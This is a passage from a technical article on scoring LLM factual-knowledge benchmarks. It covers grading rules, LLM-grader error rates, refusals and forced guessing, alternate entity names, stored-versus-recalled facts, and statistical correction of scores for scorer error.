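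Subtracting the scores in this order can overstate the effect of format. A reply like "Justice Alito wrote the opinion" may need both an alias and containment to pass, but the calculation counts it only as a gain from containment. A fourth score, for containment of the main name alone, separates these cases. Suppose a model scores 10% under exact match, 15% with aliases, 50% when the main name may appear anywhere in the reply and 70% when any alias may. Allowing aliases alone then adds 5 points, allowing extra words alone adds 40, and the remaining 15 come from replies that need both.

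The format of a reply can affect its score even on tests where aliases don't matter. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test in which the model only has to pick an option. The model scored 4.8% under exact match and 67.8% with an LLM grader, because nine in ten of its replies did not begin with a valid option label.

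A large gain from lenient scoring therefore often means that the model replied in the wrong format, which a longer alias list will not fix. Asking for the answer alone and including several examples in the prompt works better. But examples can change which answer a model gives. Under human marking, InstructGPT scored 4.4 points higher with examples than without, so the two prompts do not measure exactly the same thing.

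### Wrong replies that get a mark

Some of the gain from containment comes from wrong replies that happen to include the gold answer. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a question about the jurisdiction of *Rummel v. Estelle*, to which the gold answer is "United States". A reply that the case applies to "the state of Louisiana, United States" is false but contains the gold answer. They looked for such replies and wrote extra rules to catch them. However, more than a third of their questions ask about jurisdiction, and a reply that names the wrong state can easily include the country's name, so the containment scores may still be somewhat too high.

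In *Not One Belief*, the researchers searched the replies of most models for negations, to catch those that name the gold answer but reject it. They had a language model read all of Mistral's replies, which were longer.

Llama 3 8B's replies also had to be trimmed. The model did not stop at the end of its turn, so its answer ran straight into the label for the next turn and whole-word matching could not find it. In one part of the experiment, trimming changed 9–19% of the marks. Reading a few dozen raw replies before scoring would reveal this kind of fault.

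Early LLM graders had trouble with long, confident replies. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, 47 of InstructGPT's 86 wrong replies contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. One reply described in detail how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, but he won it in 1976. InstructGPT, used as a grader, accepted 30 of these 47 replies, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Because they accepted such replies, InstructGPT and BEM both scored the version of InstructGPT that was given no examples above the version that was given some, while human markers ranked them the other way round.

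*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 LLM graders on replies from nine models to 400 TriviaQA questions. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the replies that named a wrong entity but only 34% of those that were not specific enough, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that says "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Some other graders accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, and some rejected replies copied word for word from the list of accepted answers.

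In the same study, containment matched human markers' judgments of individual replies much less often than the best graders did, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. All nine models had five examples in their prompts, and the chat models were also instructed to be brief. This probably kept the replies similar in style, so containment made similar errors for every model. Kamalloo and colleagues compared systems with very different styles, and string matching produces misleading rankings in such comparisons.

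### How accurate graders are now

Newer graders mostly make the opposite error and reject correct replies. Feng and colleagues had people fact-check 400 replies to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA without seeing the accepted answers. The replies came from five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the LLM grader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was recent.

In the table below, the rejection rate is 1 − S and the acceptance rate is F. The last two columns use the scoring identity to calculate the score of a hypothetical model that answers 60% of questions about famous entities correctly and 20% of those about obscure ones.

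| Rule | Correct replies rejected | Wrong replies accepted | Score on famous entities (true value 60%) | Score on obscure entities (true value 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 11% | 4% |
| Containment | 28% | 6% | 45% | 19% |
| BEM | 15% | 40% | 67% | 49% |
| LLM grader | 20% | 3% | 49% | 18% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 58% | 24% |

For rules that give partial credit, the score is the average credit rather than the share of replies accepted. BEM's score is fairly close to the true value for famous entities but more than double the true value for obscure ones, because it accepts so many wrong replies. The LLM grader's score is fairly accurate for obscure entities but 11 points too low for famous ones. The calculation assumes that each rule makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of entity, which may not be true.

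The rates also depend on which models wrote the replies. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct replies (42%) from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Containment rejected 19 of the correct replies and accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones.

A grader of this kind wrongly accepted 5 of the 624 replies that the researchers used for development. It wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of gold answers was incomplete.

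FactForm, the researchers' own grader, reduces the problem by accepting replies that match a gold answer and checking the rest against Wikipedia. It chooses its search terms from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong reply can't affect what it finds. FactForm more than halves the wrong rejections, but it also accepts more wrong replies than the simpler grader does.

Other recent studies report that graders agree with human markers around 90% of the time, with some graders too strict and others too generous. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions rejected 15% of the replies that people had accepted and accepted 3% of those they had rejected, which lowered the model's score from 72% to 62%. For *ListQA*, a grader marked 3,313 items in list answers, agreed with people on 92.8% of them and was slightly too strict overall. GPT-5.6 Sol, the grader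 in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, was slightly generous. It scored four leading models 1 to 2 points higher than people did and ranked them in the same order.

High agreement does not guarantee an accurate score. If a grader agrees with people on 92% of replies, its score can be 8 points off when its errors all go the same way, or exactly right when they cancel out, so evaluators need to measure how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects their own replies. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that a human annotator agreed with one grader, Llama 3.3 70B, on 93.2% of the first answers in their sample, but a second grader, GPT-OSS-120B, gave scores 2.4 to 2.6 points lower on the same test. That difference is large enough to reorder closely matched models if their developers use different graders.

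A grader should always see the gold answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared graders on mathematics problems. Their measure of agreement is 1 when the verdicts are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the gold answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with the gold answer. Seeing the gold answer probably helps even more with obscure facts, which the grader may not know.

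Graders do not always follow the gold answer, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced gold answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 graders would still mark replies by them. On FreshQA, a benchmark that includes facts that change, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6% when the replacements were plausible and from 97.1% to 64.3% when they were random. It tended to reject replies that agreed with the replacement, as if relying on its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 0.3 and 2.4 points, respectively. Graders did worse when the replacement was a famous person.

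A grader model could wrongly reject answers that have changed since its training. For example, a grader with a 2025 cutoff might reject "John Ternus" as Apple's current chief executive even when that is the gold answer. Accepting exact and alias matches before using the grader prevents this error for short replies.

### Choosing a rule

Using an LLM to grade only the replies that exact match rejects saves money and seems to lose little accuracy. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, got similar scores whether the LLM graded every reply or only the rejected ones. Their tests used reading questions, where the model receives a passage containing the answer.

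On 1,288 replies that people had marked, the best grader's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The exact-match figure may be too low for ordinary replies, because the sample contains no exact matches from Llama 3.1 70B, although that model matched exactly on 61% of the questions in one of the four datasets. Changing the wording of the grader's prompt made little difference.

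Accuracy varied more with the kind of answer. The correlation was 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names and 0.77 for places, but only 0.35 for jobs, although there were only 72 replies about jobs. When asked which profession two people shared, one model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The gold answer was "actor", and the grader accepted the reply although the human marker had not. A grader therefore needs a rule for replies that add wrong items to a right one.

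The table suggests a rule for each common kind of answer. It leaves out F1 because F1 handles names poorly, and BEM because it accepts far more wrong replies than current LLM graders do.

| Kind of answer | Suggested rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter, or yes or no | Extract the letter or word, then use exact match | How many replies contain no valid option |
| Year, count or measurement | Convert it to a number and compare it with an accepted range | Units and rounding |
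| Full date | Convert it to a standard form, then compare | Replies that give only the year |
| Person, organisation or title of a work | Alias matching, then an LLM grader for the rest | Incomplete names that could mean someone else |
| Place | Alias matching, then an LLM grader with a stated level of detail | Wrong places inside the right country |
| Job or description | LLM grader with a rule for missing and extra items | A larger sample of verdicts by hand |
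| List | LLM grader, item by item | Missing items as well as wrong ones |
| Fact that changed recently | Alias matching, then a recent LLM grader with instructions to follow the gold answer | Correct new answers that the grader rejects |
| Answer inside a long reply | LLM grader with instructions to mark only what the question asks | Replies that name several candidates or contain invented detail |

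The grader's instructions are part of the benchmark, and Haas and colleagues revised them as well as the questions when they made SimpleQA Verified. Test makers should publish these instructions and the grader's exact version. They should also report the exact-match, alias and containment scores next to the grader's, which takes little extra work because software can calculate all three from the same replies. If a model scores 10% under exact match, 12% with aliases and 65% under either containment or the grader, readers can see that it knew most of the answers but gave them in the wrong format.

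## Re-testing the questions a model missed

After fair scoring, the remaining misses are refusals and wrong answers. A tester can ask these questions again with help, and each success narrows down why the model failed the first time.

Re-testing only the questions a model missed biases the result, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. It will miss about 100, and if the tester repeats those word for word, it will get about 50 right. If the re-test adds help, only the gain beyond plain repetition can be attributed to that help. The tester should also give the same help on questions the model answered correctly, to see how many of those answers become wrong.

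### Refusals

Refusals are the easiest misses to re-test, because the tester only has to ask for a guess. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, found in 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Because Haiku answered only 18% of the questions, it could not have scored higher than that, even if it knew more of the answers.

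In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction to each question. It describes the task as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes and asks for the model's single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording after testing nine instructions, and the questions with no instruction, on 12 models. Among the models it re-tested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired the old scores. Its note on the change does not compare accuracy before and after, so it is unclear how many of the refused questions the models could have answered correctly.

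Some evaluators instead correct for refusals by reporting accuracy on attempted questions, which is unfair when models attempt very different shares of the questions. In two older results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and 54.1% of those it attempted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% and 55.9%. Dividing each model's first figure by its second shows that Opus attempted about 35% of the questions and Gemini about 99%.

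The two models look almost equally knowledgeable on attempted questions, but Opus chose which questions to attempt. If it could tell even roughly which answers it knew, it mostly skipped questions it was likely to get wrong, and would have scored below 54.1% if it had answered every question. The overall score of 19.2% is unfair to Opus, because it counts every skipped question as one it could not answer. If Opus had guessed right on one in five of those, its score would have been about 32%. Finding its actual score would require making it answer the questions it skipped.

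Instructing a model to guess can overstate what it knows, because some guesses will be right by luck. The risk is small for the 41% of SimpleQA Verified questions that have a date or number as the answer, and larger for the 15% that ask for a place. Asking each question several times exposes random guesses, but not educated ones, such as guessing someone's country from their name. Forced answers also differ from what users get when they ask an ordinary question. It is therefore best to report both the accuracy with the instruction to guess and the refusal rate without it.

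### When wrong guesses lose marks

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, take the opposite approach and tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An LLM grader sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), which gives three measures:

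**accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)**

**hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)**

**net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)**

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. The net score subtracts a mark for each wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Suppose a right answer gains one mark, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal scores zero. A model with probability x of being right then scores x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 marks on average by guessing, so guessing raises its expected score only if x is above one half. A model that follows this rule will refuse a question that it would get right 40% of the time, so its accuracy will understate how many questions it could have answered correctly.

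The net score does not measure knowledge alone either. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, has since removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. The table compares two models on the new version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the accuracy and net score of Claude Fable 5.1 and the hallucination rate and net score of Gemini 4 Carbon. The other values are approximations calculated from the formulas.

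| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave more correct answers, but Carbon has the higher net score because it gave so few wrong ones. Carbon may know as much as Fable. If it could guess right on a quarter of the questions in the fourth column, its accuracy would also be about 68%.

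Newer models vary in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but has a hallucination rate of 59%. It already guesses on most questions it can't answer, so an instruction to guess would probably raise its accuracy less than Carbon's. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the avoidance of wrong guesses separately in its overall ranking, and gives accuracy twice as much weight.

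### Another name for the same entity

A model may have learned a fact about an entity without connecting it to the name in the question. Accepting more versions of the answer does not solve this problem, because it comes from the different names for the question's subject. To measure it, Nishida and colleagues built RedirectQA from 14,672 Wikidata facts. They asked about each fact using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, then asked again using at least one other name that redirects to that article. They tested 13 models, most of them open, and gave each one 15 sample questions and answers first.

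Changing the name in a question can make a model's answer right or wrong. When asked which sport José García Castro plays, Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered baseball. When the question used the name "Pepillo II" instead, the model correctly answered soccer. It also correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but misidentified "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, as an actor.

The effect depended on the type of name. The table ranks the types by how often a model was either right under both names or wrong under both.

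| Type of name | Example | Questions with such a name | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "J M Coetzee" for J. M. Coetzee | 4,928 | Highest |
| Common error | "Stan Covaleski" for Stan Coveleski | 2,884 | Usually in between |
| Alternative name or abbreviation | "NYT" for The New York Times | 8,667 | Lowest |

Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they contain familiar words. Larger models were often more consistent, but even GPT-4o-mini sometimes switched between right and wrong answers.

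An earlier trial shows how many more right answers a tester could get by trying another name. Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia-12B 14,489 pairs of questions based on PopQA, with the usual name in one question and another name in the other. The model was right under both names in 4,285 pairs and wrong under both in 6,775. It was right only under the usual name in 2,821 pairs and only under the other name in 608.

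Using the other name therefore corrected 608 of 7,383 misses (8%), but it also turned 2,821 of 7,106 correct answers (40%) into misses. A tester who re-tested only the original misses would see only the gain. Some of that gain may also be luck, since many PopQA questions have answers that are easy to guess. For example, "Pepillo II" may sound like a footballer's name.

When a model misses a question that uses an unusual name, it may only be failing to recognize whose name it is. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same entity, and included false pairs as a check. The average of its accuracy on true pairs and its accuracy on false pairs was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

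However, models do transfer some knowledge between different names for the same entity. In the models whose training text the researchers could search, accuracy was higher for entities that the text mentioned more often, counting all their names, even after allowing for how often the name in the question appeared. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.2.

Trying other names will probably turn few misses into correct answers if the benchmark already uses the usual names. It helps more when the test maker took a birth name or an abbreviation from a database. Newer models probably handle such names better, but a tester should still use the name most texts use.

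### Whether the fact is stored

If a model still fails, the tester can use Calderon and colleagues' method to check whether it stores the fact at all. They use Wikipedia passages and ordinary questions to separate stored facts from known ones, and they turn reasoning off for the storage tasks so that the model cannot work out the answer from other facts.

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts that are hard to guess and do not change over time, wrote questions about them, and discarded any fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to one of the questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. In the storage task, the model being tested reads a description of Love and Money that stops just before Paterson's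 name. The ordinary questions ask who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three others.

The table shows results for six of the 13 models. The last column counts a fact if the model knew it either with or without reasoning, so it gives the model two chances.

| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
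| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The passages do not make the answers obvious, since Gemma 3 1B read them too and passed on only 14% of the facts. But larger models are better at guessing from context, so the high storage rates of the strongest models may be somewhat overstated. These rates also apply only to facts in Wikipedia, which developers use heavily in training. A model probably stores far fewer of the facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a company report.

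The researchers also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least viewed fifth.

| Model | Popular facts stored | Obscure facts stored | Stored popular facts known | Stored obscure facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 83.8% | 73.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1% | 65.4% | 56.5% | 32.5% |

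GPT-5 knows about 77% of the popular facts and 48% of the obscure ones, calculated by multiplying the share of facts it stores by the share of stored facts it knows. If it stored obscure facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, it would know 52% of them, closing only about 4 points of the 29-point gap. By these definitions, strong models are more accurate on popular facts mostly because they recall them better, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Failure to store facts matters more for smaller models such as Gemma 3 27B.

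Reasoning before answering helps most with obscure facts. It raised the share of stored facts that GPT-5 knew from 53% to 79% for obscure facts and from 78% to 94% for popular ones. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but did not know without it, compared with 5–20% of the facts they did not store.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has stored, because these facts don't require deduction. The contrast between stored and unstored facts supports this, although the unstored facts are probably also harder to guess. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored another 11–12% of the facts but failed to recall them even with reasoning.

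### Why the gap between stored and known is partly built in

The two definitions are not equally strict. To store a fact, a model needs one success in two tasks, but to know it, it needs four successes in four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently of the others:

**stored = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%**

**known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%**

This imaginary model does equally well with and without the passage, yet it seems unable to recall a third of its facts. The definitions can also create most of the contrast between popular and obscure facts. If the chance of passing is 90% for popular facts and 80% for obscure ones, the model counts as storing 99% and 96% of them but recalling only 66% and 41%. A uniform difference of 10 points becomes a gap of 3 points in storage and 25 in recall. The corresponding gaps for Gemini 3 Pro are 3.5 and 21.4 points.

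This calculation exaggerates the problem because success on one question makes success on another more likely. It seems fairly accurate for the two directions of a question, though. GPT-5 passed both direct questions, in which the answer is the entity that comes later in the source text, for 83% of the facts it stored. It passed both reverse questions for 74%. If the results for the two directions were unrelated, it would have passed all four questions for 61% of the stored facts, and the actual figure was about 65%.

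Most benchmarks ask each question in only one direction, so the results for direct questions are a better guide to how much recall failures lower an ordinary score. On those questions, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it stored and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 13%, about half their rates of 35% and 26% on all four. These failures are still much more common than missing facts, which make up about 5% of the total for GPT-5 and 2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

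Calderon and colleagues first required more than half of the replies to be correct. When they raised the threshold to 99%, so that every gradable reply had to be correct, the strongest models still stored nearly all the facts. A few lucky replies are therefore unlikely to explain the high rates of storage, but the stricter threshold does not correct for the different numbers of questions.

A fairer comparison would ask the same question with and without the passage. WikiProfile already has suitable pairs, because one of its storage tasks adds a direct question to the passage with only minor edits. A tester using another benchmark could make such a pair for each missed question, as long as the passage does not contain the answer.

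The researchers found no significant difference in success rates between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and more conversational ones. But the model may have answered different facts correctly under each wording, so a missed question is still worth asking again in other words.

Models do much better on reverse questions when they can choose from four options. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 91% of the stored facts in the reverse direction, compared with 86% in the direct one. So it often seems to store the connection in both directions even when it can't produce the answer without options. However, options let a model rule out wrong answers, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of storage than an answer the model writes itself.

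### Supplying the start of the answer

A smaller hint is the first token of the answer, meaning the first word or piece of a word that a language model would write. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the researchers started the model's reply with the first token of the gold answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English benchmarks. The main results exclude one-token answers, since the hint would have been the whole answer.

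This cue corrected 40–49% of the misses in 13 models and 22–33% in the three weakest. Llama 3.1 70B missed 3,058 of 12,253 questions. The cue corrected 47% of those misses but made 4% of the model's correct answers wrong. The larger models made fewer mistakes to begin with, but among them the share of misses corrected hardly changed with size.

The gain depends on using the right token. When the researchers tried a random token as the opening instead, accuracy fell by about 23 points on average. In further checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.

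These checks do not show that the model had stored the answer, because the right token also provides information about the answer. In the researchers' example, someone who never learned which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". The results in other languages fit this objection. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the cue helped much less than in English.

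To separate knowledge from guessing, the researchers gave four models two possible starts to the answer for each question. One was right, and the other came from the answer to a different question of the same type, such as "L" for London. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's most likely first tokens, and chose pairs of starts to which the model had given about equal probability. They then measured how confidently the model continued from each start.

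The models were more confident after the right start in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a model recognises the right start in some cases and favours either start at random in the rest, it would have to recognise it in 20–33% of cases to produce these results. This is good evidence that models store some answers they do not give, but only for a minority of the questions.

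The paper's other argument is weaker. When Llama 3.1 70B had 16 attempts at each question with reasoning, it solved 62% of the misses that the cue had corrected, which is not far above the 47% it solved among all its misses. The researchers treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model stores the fact. This is a much looser test than the one Calderon and colleagues use, and lucky guesses are much more likely to pass it.

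### Answers that a model ranks first but does not give

A model's internal activity can also contain information that its replies do not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by ranking possible answers to a question and calculating

**K = (correct–incorrect pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all such pairs)**

This K is different from the K in the scoring identity. If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer ranks above three of the wrong ones, K is 0.75.

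The researchers ranked the answers in two ways. The first used probabilities observable in the model's output, such as how likely the model is to write each answer. The second used a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when the classifier's ranking is better than every ranking based on output probabilities.

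"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the gold answer if it was missing. It then compared rankings of these answers based on the model's hidden states (internal) with rankings based on its output probabilities (external). It scored each ranking by K, the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one ranked higher. For every model, the internal ranking had a higher K than the best external one, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

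For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the gold answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Asking the same question again would be almost useless in these cases. The classifier could not have memorised the answers, because the researchers trained it on different questions. It may have learned some general signs of a correct answer, but these alone would be unlikely to put the gold answer above every wrong one so often.

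Little of this hidden knowledge is easy to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the classifier choose from the sampled answers, accuracy improved by 12% in relative terms over the model's usual answers. They estimate that it could improve by another 40% if the model generated the right answers often enough for the classifier to choose them. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have.

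### Which kinds of help should count

If a model can recall a fact only with help, whether that fact counts as known depends on the purpose of the test. The fact is of little use to someone who asks a plain question, but it matters to a developer, because more training text may do little for a fact the model already stores, while better recall would help.

A sensible rule is to credit a correct answer only if the help contained no information about it. An instruction to guess or extra time to reason contains none, so the model has to supply the answer itself. A first token or a list of options contains part of the answer, and only someone who already has the answer can provide it. If answers given with such hints counted, a test maker could keep raising the score by lengthening the hint until it was the whole answer.

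| Help | Who can provide it | How to count a success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to guess | Any user | As recalled, after allowing for lucky guesses |
| Reasoning before answering | Any user, if the model supports it | As recalled with reasoning, in a separate column |
| Another name for the subject | A user who knows the name | As recalled, unless the name hints at the answer |
| The passage before the answer | Someone with the source text | As stored |
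| A list of options | Someone with the answer | As weak evidence of storage |
| The first token of the answer | Someone with the answer | As weak evidence of storage |
| A classifier that reads internal activity | A researcher with access to the model | As evidence of storage |

Only the first three kinds of help should raise a score for recalled facts, and the tester should still report the original score. The other four are useful for explaining the remaining misses.

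If a model fails all of these checks, it probably never learned the fact, but the question may also be faulty. Calderon and colleagues reviewed by hand the 237 facts with at least one question that four leading models all failed. They removed 43 (18%) because the fact or its questions were low quality. When a model keeps missing a question, a tester should therefore recheck the gold answer before concluding that the model doesn't know the fact.

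## Correcting the score and seeing which conclusions change

The scoring rule misgrades some of the original replies, regardless of the re-test results. A test maker who measures how often this happens can correct the score without grading every reply by hand.

### Measuring the scorer's errors

The test maker draws a random sample of replies from each popularity band, has people mark them and compares their marks with the scorer's. Suppose people judge 100 replies about obscure entities correct and 100 wrong. If the scorer accepted 70 of the correct replies and 10 of the wrong ones, S is 0.70 and F is 0.10.

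The correction comes from the scoring identity. Let A be the share of all replies that the scorer marked correct and T the share that really are correct, which the identity writes as K·R. Then A = T·S + (1 − T)·F, and solving for T gives

**T = (A − F) / (S − F)**

If the scorer marked 40% of the obscure replies correct, the true share is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

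The replies to check have to be sampled at random, because the ones that look most worth checking are unusually hard to score. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, 67% of its flags were correct in a sample with many difficult replies, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

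The people marking the sample should not see the scorer's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended products and films, displayed the LLM judge's verdict on its labelling form. It acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards the judge's, which makes a scorer look more accurate than it is.

### How the scorer can change the popularity gap

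Each band needs its own sample because S and F may differ between bands. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about popular entities and 50% of those about obscure ones, a true gap of 30 points. The table shows the gap that would be measured with different scorers.

| Correct replies accepted (popular, obscure) | Wrong replies accepted | Popular score | Obscure score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
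| 100%, 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 90%, 90% | 0% | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| 90%, 70% | 0% | 72% | 35% | 37 |
| 70%, 90% | 0% | 56% | 45% | 11 |
| 90%, 70% | 10% | 74% | 40% | 34 |

Strict scoring can therefore exaggerate the effect of popularity or hide most of it. The gap could be 37 points if the accepted-answer lists miss unusual spellings of obscure people's names, or 11 points if the benchmark has only one gold answer per question, since famous entities tend to have more names for a model to choose from.

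Each band's score falls by T(1 − S) because the scorer rejects some correct replies, and rises by (1 − T)F because it accepts some wrong ones. In the third row, the popular band loses 8 points and the obscure band loses 15, so the gap between them grows by 7.

Even when the scorer's error rates are the same in both bands, they multiply the gap by S − F. A lenient scorer with S = 0.95 and F = 0.20 would shrink a 30-point gap to 22.5 points.

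Crayton found this kind of distortion in a comparison between prompts. Six models answered questions about things that do not exist and then received follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer agreed with reference labels on 92% of replies in a balanced sample. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one when measured with the automatic scorer. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Those labels came from another language model rather than from people, but labeling with a second model also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

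### How far to trust a corrected score

A corrected score depends on estimates of A, S and F, and each adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three. Leaving out their small adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin of error is about

**1.96 × √[A(1 − A)/n + T²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − T)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (S − F)**

Here n is the number of replies the scorer marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong replies in the hand-marked sample.

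The next table applies this to the last scorer in the previous table, with 1,000 questions and 200 hand-marked replies in each band. It also shows two simpler methods. One uses only the hand-marked replies. The other subtracts the scorer's average in the sample from the human average and adds the difference to the scorer's full score. For obscure entities, the scorer marked 40% of the sample correct and people marked 50%, so this method adds 10 points.

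| Method | Popular | Obscure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked replies only | 80% ± 6 | 50% ± 7 | 30 ± 9 |
| Correction formula | 80% ± 6 | 50% ± 10 | 30 ± 12 |
| Full score plus the sample's average difference | 80% ± 5 | 50% ± 7 | 30 ± 8 |

The correction formula gives the widest margin for the gap because this scorer is too inaccurate for the formula to work well. With S = 0.97 and F = 0.03, the formula's margin for obscure entities would be about 4 points, narrower than the 7 from hand marking alone. If a scorer is equally accurate on correct and wrong replies, Lee and colleagues' results imply that it must be right at least 85% of the time for the formula to beat hand marking, even with unlimited test questions. None of the seven LLM graders they tried met their condition for beating hand marking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini met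 it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Adding the average difference is usually the better method for a random sample of the tested model's own replies. The formula is more useful when the sample has a different mix of correct and wrong replies, for example because the test maker collected extra wrong ones to estimate F. Lee and colleagues show that the average-difference method is biased in this case, while the formula remains accurate as long as S and F stay the same.

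*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of correct cases in the hand-marked sample from 30% to 70%. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while another method, which uses graders' scores on a continuous scale, was off by as much as 14 points. But that method's margins of error were one-ninth as wide, which makes it attractive when the sample matches the test.

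With this formula, a test maker can also use one hand-marked sample to correct the scores of several models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. This works only if the scorer makes errors at the same rate on every model's replies. That is doubtful for factual questions, since exact match's rejection rate differed so much between Feng and colleagues' two sets of replies. F can also differ between models, because scorers reject a plain refusal more easily than a confident wrong answer, and some models refuse far more often than others.

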